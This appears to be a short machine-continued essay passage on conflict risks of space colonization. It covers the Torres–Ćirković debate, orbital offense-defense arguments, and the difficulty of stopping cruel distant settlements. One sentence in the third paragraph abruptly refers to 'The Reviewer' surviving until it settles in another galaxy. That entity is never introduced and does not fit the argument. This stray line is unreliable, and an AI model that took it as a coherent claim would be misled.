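The philosopher Émile Torres and the astronomer Milan Ćirković disagreed about how dangerous settled space would be. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Torres expected settlers to diverge into many kinds of beings with different interests and terrible weapons. Torres thought they would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and doubted that deterrence would work. Ćirković replied in *Space Colonization Remains the Only Long-Term Option for Humanity* (2019) that this picture of a war of all against all was largely flawed, and feared that taking it too seriously would delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

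Distance affects both sides of that argument, because it makes law harder to enforce but also increases the resources needed for war. Torres's conclusion is much stronger if vacuum decay or something like it is possible, because an attacker could use such a weapon without sending an invasion fleet. Ćirković's concern about delay is less persuasive if nobody else is racing, because galaxies move out of reach so slowly.

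Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in the space around the Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving equipment through space and in tracking satellites favour the attacker. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief that attack has the advantage a misperception that leads states to reject ways of reassuring each other and to build more weapons. Both nevertheless recommend investing in defence. Satellites are fragile, and their enemies are seconds away, whereas enemies in another galaxy would be millions of years away. The Reviewer might be safe once it had settled in another galaxy, but it would first have to survive a period in which distance gave it little protection.

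Strong defences would protect cruel societies as well as kind ones. If a settlement tortured its inhabitants or created minds to make them suffer, outsiders might be unable to stop it. Even a coalition that held most of the universe's resources might find that a rescue would use too many of them, or that the rulers would kill their victims before help arrived. Anyone who wanted to prevent this would have to impose some rules before the settlers left, while a common authority could still reach them.
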